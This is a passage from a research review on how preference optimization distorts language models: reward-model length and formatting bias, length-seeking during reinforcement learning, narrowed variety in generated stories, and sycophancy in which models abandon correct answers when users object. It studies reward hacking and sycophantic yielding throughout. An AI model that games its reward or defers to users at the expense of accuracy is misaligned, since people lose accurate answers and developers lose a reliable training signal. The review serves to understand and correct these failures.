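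So the style bias also affects tasks whose answers are easy to check. Liu and colleagues identified the errors in the mathematics and code answers with answer keys and unit tests, so a program could have caught them. If mathematics and code answers seem less inflated in practice, one likely reason is that developers seldom use such a reward model to score them.

A reward model can also have the opposite bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO-trained model that can also serve as a reward model, was right more often when style favored the wrong answer (69.4%) than when it favored the correct one (57.5%).

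### Whether people want the longer answer

A longer answer may cover more cases, give reasons or address a likely follow-up question. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. In the data Zhang and colleagues studied, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. People also chose answers with lists and bold text more often. GPT-4 showed the same tendencies more strongly and also favored emojis and links, which people did not.

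These votes don't separate length from quality, because a better model may write longer answers for good reasons. Arena's style-controlled rankings adjust for this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + c · difference in style).

The style difference covers length and Markdown features, each with its own coefficient c estimated from the votes. The models' strengths after this adjustment estimate how they would compare if their answers had the same style. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark judged by a language model, makes a similar adjustment for length. Both methods can overcorrect. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes part of a real advantage.

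Showing people two versions of the same answer is a more direct test. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or list structure, and then rewrite the results to remove that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided each result.

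Automated judges picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. People also seemed to like lists in answers to these short, single-sentence questions. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model to counteract its preference for lists, its disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

The automated judges picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, a much weaker tendency than for lists, but reward models disagreed with people substantially more often about length than about lists. Length was also among the features on which language models acting as judges disagreed with people most.

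This is evidence against padding more than against thoroughness. One original answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version uses phrases like "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification" and adds only a few details. Someone who dislikes it might still choose a longer answer that explained how much exercise is enough. A test of thoroughness would have to vary useful information and padding separately, across questions that call for different amounts of detail.

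These results suggest that people often want lists in chat, at least for short questions, but that rewarding length itself also rewards words people would rather not read. Longer or more formatted answers alone therefore don't show that a chat model has degraded. A study that reports them as damage has measured a change in style and, on the measurement view, needs a separate judgment of quality.

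### Removing the bias

Developers of reward models now routinely try to remove the effect of length on reward. *RRM* does this by augmenting the preference data, and language models trained with its reward write shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model. The method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* produced higher length-controlled win rates than the baselines and usually shorter answers. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), training the reward model with a causal regularization term worked better than adding a length penalty to an ordinary one.

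To reduce formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. An extra loss term pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting toward zero, and only the quality score is used after training. With this method, the reward model scored the bold version higher in 50.5% of pairs, down from 89%, and the list version higher in 53%, down from 92.5%, with little effect on accuracy in chat. Deleting every pair that contained formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

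More recently, some reward models have overcorrected for the bias toward long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without becoming wrong. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 185 and a wordy correct one of about 475. An older reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models showed the opposite pattern, and in some cases they scored the incorrect answer above the wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the original bias.

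Their own remedy edits the internal state of a reward model that is already trained. They average the model's internal states over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and remove this direction from the internal state before the model computes its score. They tested this on chat prompts with 64 candidate answers each. Across the five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-controlled win rates rose for four of the five.

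The starting value of 0.10 is well below the comparable correlations from 2023, which were between 0.55 and 0.72. The prompts and language models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that length bias in good reward models has become much weaker. Chat is no easier to verify than it was in 2023, but developers could reduce this bias because length is far easier to measure than the quality of an answer. The verifiability view would have to allow for tasks that are hard to check but where the flaw in the reward is easy to find.

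### Length under language-model judges

Reducing a reward model's length bias before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the bias stays small. MiniMax trained its 2025 reasoning model on open-ended tasks using generative reward models, which compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. According to the technical report *MiniMax-M1* (2025), these reward models favored longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The developers had tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the architecture, but these measures frequently failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began.

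They therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model immediately if outputs gained reward by getting longer without any improvement in task success or depth of reasoning. The report shows that length-seeking remained a practical problem in 2025, but not how large a problem, because it doesn't say how often this happened or how much longer the outputs became. The need for repeated correction also fits the reward-error view, since an offline test may not cover the answers the model produces during training.

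Length-seeking also occurs outside chat. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites search queries for a video service and learns from a relevance model's scores. In a pilot, the system added clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model gave some credit for overlapping words. The system also cut off queries at a maximum length before scoring them, so text beyond the limit didn't affect the reward. The developers had to add separate penalties for length and for exceeding the limit. Rubrics can similarly encourage long answers, since every extra statement is another chance to satisfy a criterion.

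### Length under exact checks

Outputs can also grow when a program checks the final answer, but most of the added length is in the reasoning before the answer, which the user doesn't have to read. Each additional token allows another step of computation, and a model can use the space to try a second approach or check its work. The program doesn't reward length, so longer reasoning earns more reward only if it leads to more correct answers.

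*MiniMax-M1* gives an idea of the benefit of a longer output limit. Its developers first trained with a limit of 40,000 tokens, then raised it in stages to 80,000. Accuracy rose from 83.3% to 86.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 80.1% to 86.8% on a set of logic puzzles. It rose only from 55.6% to 56.0% on a test of software repair and stayed at 44.7% on a test of general assistance. The later training also used harder problems, so the gains can't all be attributed to the longer limit.

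Some of the added length was still useless. As the limit rose, failed attempts lengthened much faster than successful ones, and the later parts of some outputs became garbled. The developers traced this to the way their training method weighted tokens in long, unsuccessful outputs. They changed the weighting and stopped any output in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

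*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a similar failure in which median length keeps rising after correctness has levelled off, typically between steps 100 and 200. It recommends averaging the loss differently so that training no longer favors extra tokens, with a hard length limit as a backstop. The reward in such a run can be entirely accurate, so growing length alone does not show reward hacking. However, Wang and colleagues do count "stalling tokens" in reasoning models as a newer form of reward hacking.

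The guide's warning sign is a rise in tokens per correct answer. On mathematics problems, this figure distinguishes productive reasoning from waste, but open-ended chat has no agreed count of correct answers, so the figure can't be calculated there.

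## Loss of variety in creative writing

Unlike excessive length in a chat answer, repetitiveness in stories can be seen only by comparing several of them. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using minimal prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half of the stories mention a lighthouse, about a quarter include someone called Elias, and 88.3% contain at least one of eleven words, among them "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian".

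The loss of variety could be reward hacking, if the reward model overrates stories with stock characters and settings. It could also follow from the training objective, which concentrates output on a few answers even when the reward is accurate. Or training on example answers may remove much of the variety before preference optimization starts.

### Common words and rare ones

Readers also notice the sameness. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), annotators read one story and decided which of two others was more similar to it. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where people write from prompts, and language models wrote stories from the same prompts. The model stories were consistently more alike than the human stories, especially when they came from the same model.

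Some variety remains, though. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words.

The repetition came from heavy use of a few rhyming pairs. Depending on the model, the most frequent 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This probably overstates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and each model wrote about 70,000. A larger corpus contains more distinct pairs, so its top 1% includes more of them and usually covers a larger share of the rhymes.

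### Four checkpoints of one model

Researchers can't tell from a finished model alone when in training it lost variety, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of its OLMo models, called checkpoints, from each stage of training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with exact checks.

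The study used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*; 230 from *Tell Me a Story*, a collection written in workshops by recruited writers; and 100 from StoryStar, a self-publishing website. It cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences and had every checkpoint write five continuations from each cut. The rest of the original story served as the human comparison.

To measure thematic movement, Li and colleagues converted each sentence into a vector representing its meaning and calculated the distance between neighboring sentences. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is high when a story stays on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when it moves in even steps. A classifier labelled the emotion of each sentence. To measure style, Li and colleagues used a second set of vectors, which represented how sentences were written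 rather than what they were about, and calculated how widely these vectors varied across continuations. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

| Measure | Human | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
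| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance relative to human | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model's jumps were more alike in size than the human writers' jumps but slightly larger on average, so the drop in unevenness does not mean that the model makes smaller jumps. Sentence order also mattered less in the final model's writing. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, unevenness fell by 0.023 for the human writers and by only 0.005 for the final model.

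In one example, a painter wakes after a painted room seemed to cross into real life. The human writer continues with the smell of bacon frying in the kitchen, which is unsettling because it is so ordinary. The base model's version opens with dread, and in the final model's version the painter sits up slowly, feeling strangely refreshed.

The final model's continuations also differed less between the three collections than the human stories did. Human stories in *The New Yorker* had a far higher share of emotionally charged sentences than those in the other two collections, and the difference between the highest and lowest shares was 17.8 percentage points. In the model's continuations, it was 3.3 points. The gap between human and model was therefore largest for *The New Yorker*, and someone who tested only StoryStar would have concluded that the model was fairly close to human writing.

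The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B wrote with less emotional charge and more even topic jumps than the base versions on every collection. Style variance changed less consistently and was higher after instruction tuning in four of the nine comparisons.

### The effect of the prompt

According to the table, style variance falls by 86% before preference optimization begins. Earlier training is not necessarily the main cause, however, because the prompts differed. The base model received only the opening of the story, whereas the later checkpoints received a chat-format instruction to continue the story in the same voice and at a given length.

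Li and colleagues therefore also gave the base model the instruction as plain text. The following results use matched sets of stories, so they differ somewhat from the figures above.

| Style variance relative to human | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
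| *Tell Me a Story* | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone removed most of the base model's excess variety. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO then each reduced the variance by the same amount. On *Tell Me a Story*, most of the loss came with supervised fine-tuning, and on StoryStar all of it came with DPO.

The base model's short continuations also inflated its style variance. They averaged 12 sentences, compared with 56 for the human endings, and averages over fewer sentences are noisier. When Li and colleagues based every estimate on eight sentences, the base model's variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human level.

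These figures compare continuations of different stories. Mode collapse concerns the answers to a single prompt, so the spread among the five continuations of the same opening is a more direct test. This spread was 0.83 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after reinforcement learning. DPO more than halved the spread, although the checkpoints before and after it had the same instructions and wrote continuations of similar length. By this measure, most of the loss occurred during preference optimization.

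The pattern is different for thematic movement. With the instruction, the base model's topic jumps on *The New Yorker* were about as uneven as the human writers' (0.100 against 0.101). Unevenness fell to 0.086 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.079 after DPO, so about two-thirds of the loss came before preference optimization.

The control doesn't isolate the effect of the chat format itself, because Li and colleagues left out the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Chat templates, which add these markers, also reduce variety, according to a 2025 paper by Yun and co-authors cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The sameness that users see in stories therefore comes partly from the chat format.

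### Training data and training stage

Previous studies don't agree on a single stage either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarizes a 2024 comparison by Robert Kirk and co-authors, in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. Kirk and co-authors found no meaningful difference for instruction following. For stories, Peeperkorn and co-authors reported in 2025 that variety dropped most steeply with DPO.

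Karouzos and colleagues show that the stage at which models lose variety depends on the training data. They followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think, the reasoning version, learned from examples written by two other models, while Instruct, which answers directly, learned from a broader mixture. They measured variety as the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, averaged over 15 tasks.

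| Version | Change with supervised fine-tuning | Change with DPO | Change with reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

All changes are percentages of the base model's variety. DPO had little effect on Think because little variety was left by then. The comparison is confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of the lost variety. Still, it shows why studying one model isn't enough to determine which training method is responsible for the loss.

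Both finished models lost 63% of the base model's variety on fiction. In effect, 16 samples from the base model contained about 6.9 different stories, and 16 from either finished model contained about 2.6. The proportional loss is close to the average over all 15 tasks, which include mathematics and code, so these figures don't show the special loss in fiction that the verifiability view predicts. Fiction had more variety to lose, and the loss matters more there because readers want stories to differ.

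The choice of measure can reverse the result. Think's stories grew more alike in meaning, but their score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the model was telling similar stories in more varied words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to track the randomness of responses, the share of unique word sequences and the spread of rewards, and to suspect collapse when all three fall together. A developer who followed this advice could have missed the narrowing in Think's stories.

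Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. These models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in fiction, but their stories were no better. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reward for creative writing. Reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily reduce variety in fiction when the reward comes from other tasks.

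### How the objective narrows output

Weighting stories by e^(r/β), as the best solution to the penalized objective does, can narrow fiction even with an accurate reward. The effect is stronger if raters also like what is familiar. Suppose that the reward for story y in response to prompt x is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x),

where q is the story's quality and α is how strongly raters favor text that the starting model was already likely to write. Putting this reward into the best solution gives

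π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(q(x, y)/β).

The last factor is the same for equally good stories, so their relative probabilities depend only on their starting probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so probability shifts from the less likely stories to the more likely ones.

For example, let α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, which makes the power 3. Suppose a model uses three equally good plots with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Cubing these gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common plot was 2.5 times as likely as the least common, and is now almost 16 times as likely.

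A slight bias among raters is enough to cause this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose the most common plot over the rarest only about 55% of the time, a preference that a developer looking at comparisons one at a time would hardly notice. As with length, actual training stops short of the best solution.

*Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Jiayi Zhang and co-authors, provides evidence that α is positive and calls the effect typicality bias. As Skobelev and colleagues describe the finding, annotators tend to favor answers to which base models assign high probability, even among answers matched on correctness. A reward model that fits these judgments perfectly will reproduce the bias, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove it. However, matching on correctness is a weak control for fiction, since a familiar story may also be the better one. The logarithmic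 form of the bias is also an assumption, chosen because it makes the result a simple power.

This account fits the poems well. Raising probabilities to a power makes rare choices rarer but never impossible, and Matthews and Hamilton found thousands of rare rhymes alongside the stock ones.

The name Elias is harder to explain. It occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels and 4.0 times in the web fiction from OLMo 3's first stage of training, compared with 2,428 times in the generated stories. If training only made common names more common, it should have favored a more ordinary name. Lighthouses are also uncommon in the later training data, where only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories include any of the eleven words. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data can't explain the pattern.

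But sharpening can make even an uncommon story type dominant if it is more common than each of the alternatives. In a hypothetical case, a model writes lighthouse stories 3% of the time and divides the remaining 97% equally among 970 other kinds, at 0.1% each. Squaring the probabilities raises the lighthouse share to 48%, and cubing them raises it to 97%.

The share of stories containing the eleven words rises through OLMo 3's training data, from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. For DPO, though, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers contain the words just as often, DPO doesn't directly train the model to favor those words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are frequent in stories without the words, and so leaves the harmless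 stories. Having OLMo's intermediate checkpoints write stories from the same five prompts would show when the lighthouses appear. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories would help explain why they do.

Another difficulty is that sharpening should be easy to reverse with temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probability distribution from which a language model randomly chooses each word. For a single choice, temperature 3 exactly cancels sharpening by a power of 3. But *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* reports that changing the temperature does little for the variety of stories, and neither does listing things to avoid in the prompt. Temperature probably does little because it acts on one word at a time. Raising it may put stranger words into the same plot long before it makes a rare plot likely.

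### Variety and quality

The narrowing would count as reward hacking only if it raised the reward without improving the stories, but individual stories do seem to improve. Karouzos and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, and it preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. That margin is too large to dismiss, despite three weaknesses in the comparison: base models often ramble, so they are easy to beat; the judge is itself a learned model; and direct judgments of creativity are error-prone and inconsistent, according to a 2026 evaluation cited in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*.

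The judge also compares one pair of stories at a time, and a reward model scores one story at a time, so neither can detect that a model has already written a thousand stories about lighthouse keepers. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Skobelev and colleagues cite, AI help likewise improved the ratings of people's individual stories but made the stories more alike.

Some of the lost variety also had no value, since incoherent stories differ greatly from one another and removing them lowers measured variety. Shypula and co-authors (2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that preference-tuned models produce more variety than other models when only high-quality answers are counted.

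Li and colleagues consider a related objection, that training removes melodrama as a good editor would. They reply that the final model overshoots the human level of emotion and ends up farther from it than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the base model was 15.5 percentage points below the human level and the final model is 16.4 above it. The gap shrinks from 26.7 points to 12.3 for conflict, and from 11.5 to 8.0 for surprise and curiosity.

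Li and colleagues' other reply is more convincing. *The New Yorker* publishes professionally edited fiction, and the final model preserves the character of this collection less than that of any other. They tested no readers and make no claim about quality, so it is unknown whether readers find the flatter continuations less compelling.

Typicality bias is the part of the explanation closest to reward hacking. If developers want good stories but raters partly reward familiar ones, the reward is wrong in a way that training can easily exploit. But if readers really prefer a familiar story when they ask for just one, the reward scores each story accurately, and the problem is using it to choose every story.

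### Restoring variety

Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety in the OLMo models' output, but it can also increase variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's rate by the rate among people, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety and a ratio below 1 means too much.

Four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level. Fine-tuning on less data could widen the gap, and on one survey the ratio for the model that began closest to the human level first rose to 2.2. On programming problems, where variety was measured by similarity instead of exact matches, two models started with too much variety and two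 with too little. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four toward the human level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's and the target's matching rates differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A model that imitates its target closely enough must therefore have about as much variety as its target. This guarantee is weak for fiction. Matching rates lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 1 nat, which is hard to achieve for a distribution over whole stories.

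The experiments didn't test fiction or include preference optimization, which could narrow the output again. The results still help explain the OLMo figures. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns the variety of its examples, and examples from two other language models vary much less than examples from thousands of people.

Other remedies change preference optimization itself. Diverse Preference Optimization, a 2025 method by Lanchantin and co-authors, builds comparisons in which the preferred answer is good but rare. In the formula above, this would counteract a positive α. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside a method by Chung and co-authors that gives unusual answers more weight in the training objective, and another method that rewards novelty and surprise directly. Rewarding novelty risks producing stories that are odd but not original, because odd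 stories are easier to write.

*Verbalized Sampling* requires no training. The user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The benefit may come mostly from asking for several answers at once. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with the request for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%.

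More specific requests may also help. Matthews and Hamilton report that the variety of model poems approaches the human level for especially rare or unusual prompts, and they advise users who want something new to avoid open-ended requests.

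## Sycophancy on questions of opinion and of fact

Sycophancy means agreeing with or yielding to the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Unlike a loss of variety in fiction, it can show up in a single conversation. Because it occurs both on questions with a correct answer and on questions of opinion, it is a good test of the verifiability view, which predicts that models will yield more on opinions than on facts. However, early studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether preference optimization causes sycophancy at all.

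### Early findings

In 2022, Ethan Perez and co-authors told models a user's views and then asked questions on which people disagree, such as questions about politics, philosophy or research. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency (recounted in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). In 2023, Jerry Wei and co-authors also found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist put the 2022 questions about language research to OpenAI's base models that same year, those models showed little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

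Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of free-form task, then looked for a cause in preference data. In comparisons collected by Anthropic, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. These results made preference optimization a plausible cause, but didn't show when training would turn such a bias into more sycophancy.

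### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for this. They consider prompts that convey a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The best solution to the penalized objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), so

odds of agreement after training = odds before training × M(agree) / M(correct).

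M(agree) is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers that the starting model writes, and M(correct) is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M(agree) is larger. Under weak optimization, where β is large, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two groups. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient used here.)

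Suppose that 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and that agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones by exactly β, with no other differences in reward. The odds of agreement start at 0.25. Training multiplies them by e, to about 0.68, so about 40% of answers now agree. Halving β without changing the rewards would raise that share to 65%.

The bias among raters can be tiny. With β = 0.04, the value Singhal and co-authors used in their experiments on answer length, the required advantage is 0.04 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, raters with this bias choose the agreeing answer 51% of the time. The full doubling is an upper limit because training stops short of the best solution.

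The increase in sycophancy also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the user. The same reward advantage raises a 1% share of agreeing answers to only 2.7%, but a 50% share to 73%. Agreement therefore increases little when the starting model is sure of a fact whatever the user believes. It could increase much more on a question of opinion, where the starting model might take either side, even if the reward has the same error. Opinion questions would then degrade first, as the verifiability view predicts, even if nobody had checked the factual answers.

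Stronger optimization can even turn an increase in sycophancy into a decrease. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and under weaker optimization (β = 2) its share of answers rises from 20% to 23%. Under stronger optimization (β = 0.5) its share falls to 4%, because the few high-scoring corrections receive most of the probability. A few highly rewarded sycophantic answers could have the opposite effect, so a reward model's average preference is not enough to predict the effect of long training.

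Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to raters' comparisons between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters accurately, the average reward advantage of agreement equals the average log-odds that they choose it over correction. Raters might favor agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If they share the misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

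### Rewards for agreeing and for correcting

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from a test set by Sharma and co-authors. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user questions the model's answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

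On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user, even though anyone could look up the correct answers. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer.

The two instructions may also have changed the tone or length of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for either. Some of the prompts also don't fit the description of a false belief about a fact. One asks for the model's favorite color, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer.

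They then tested whether the difference in reward predicts behavior. Best-of-N selection chose sycophantic answers more often as N grew on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and made them less common on the other prompts. This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. It does show that a difference measured on answers written to order carries over to answers another model writes without such instructions. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but this comparison covered only one pair of existing models.

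### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · log(M(agree) / M(correct)), or zero if this is negative.

In the 20% example, λ equals β, which cancels the advantage and keeps the share at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is closest in KL to the result of ordinary RLHF. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the starting model already had. They also describe a simpler version with one penalty for all prompts.

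The correction remains theoretical. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-N, but nobody has measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one. The correction requires a detector of agreement, which the model could learn to fool during training, and knowledge that the user's belief is false. Developers can get that knowledge when a question has an answer key, but a contested opinion may have no correct answer, so the correction would depend on verifiability.

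### Firmness and influence

Studies of sycophancy usually count how often a model changes its answer. The count depends both on how far the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- OLMo 2: base, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and released versions
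- Llama 3.1: base and released versions
- Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and released versions
- Qwen2.5: base and released versions
- Mistral: base and released versions

The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; ARC-Challenge, on science; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; and a set from Sharma and co-authors. Each question appeared once by itself and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." From the probabilities that the model gave to the answer letters, Yao and colleagues calculated

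gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested answer 10%, while the trained model gives them 98% and 0.5%. The gaps in natural log probability are 1.9 and 5.3, so the same push of 3 changes the base model's answer but not the trained model's.

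Post-training made the models much firmer, multiplying the typical lead of their first choice over their second by between 2 and 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the datasets and by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. When the claim came with the question, the firmer models switched answers less often than their base versions, even though the claim shifted their preferences at least as much. Firmness also makes them less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user is right.

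Deference to a claim in the prompt was already present in every base model. Yao and colleagues compared the effects of ten pairs of suggestions, such as a statement from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The same suggestion had the stronger effect in both the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases.

Much of this effect comes from the mere mention of an option rather than from anyone's opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, a professor's or user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a bare mention. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added between two and four units, while in the models descended from Llama 3.1 it added about as much as in the base model. The tendency to defer therefore comes from pretraining,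 but later training greatly strengthened it in three of the five lineages.

### Objections after the model has answered

The results change when the user objects to an answer the model has already given. One objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason or alternative answer. Yao and colleagues used the chat format for all the models and sorted the questions the model had answered correctly into fifths by firmness. They excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped replying with a letter.

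When correct MMLU answers are grouped into fifths by how firmly each model held them, the three remaining base models abandoned at most 20% of the answers in almost every fifth, and almost none in the firmest. Qwen2.5 exceeded 20% in its two least firm fifths. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model at every level of firmness. The base models were not as resistant on the two-option questions from Sharma and co-authors.

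Naming a wrong answer had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" accompanied the question, the post-trained models switched answers on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When it came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. Every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base switched on all of its firmest answers, and the released Mistral and Llama models switched on nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter. The post-trained models differ less clearly from the base models here, since the Llama 3.1 base also switched about half the time, regardless of how firm its answer had been.

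Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that base models are generally swayed much less than their tuned versions by cues, including casual hints, wrongly labelled examples and invented earlier replies from the assistant. Both studies support the view that training after pretraining makes models easier to sway in conversation, but neither implies that preference optimization is the stage responsible.

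### Supervised fine-tuning or DPO

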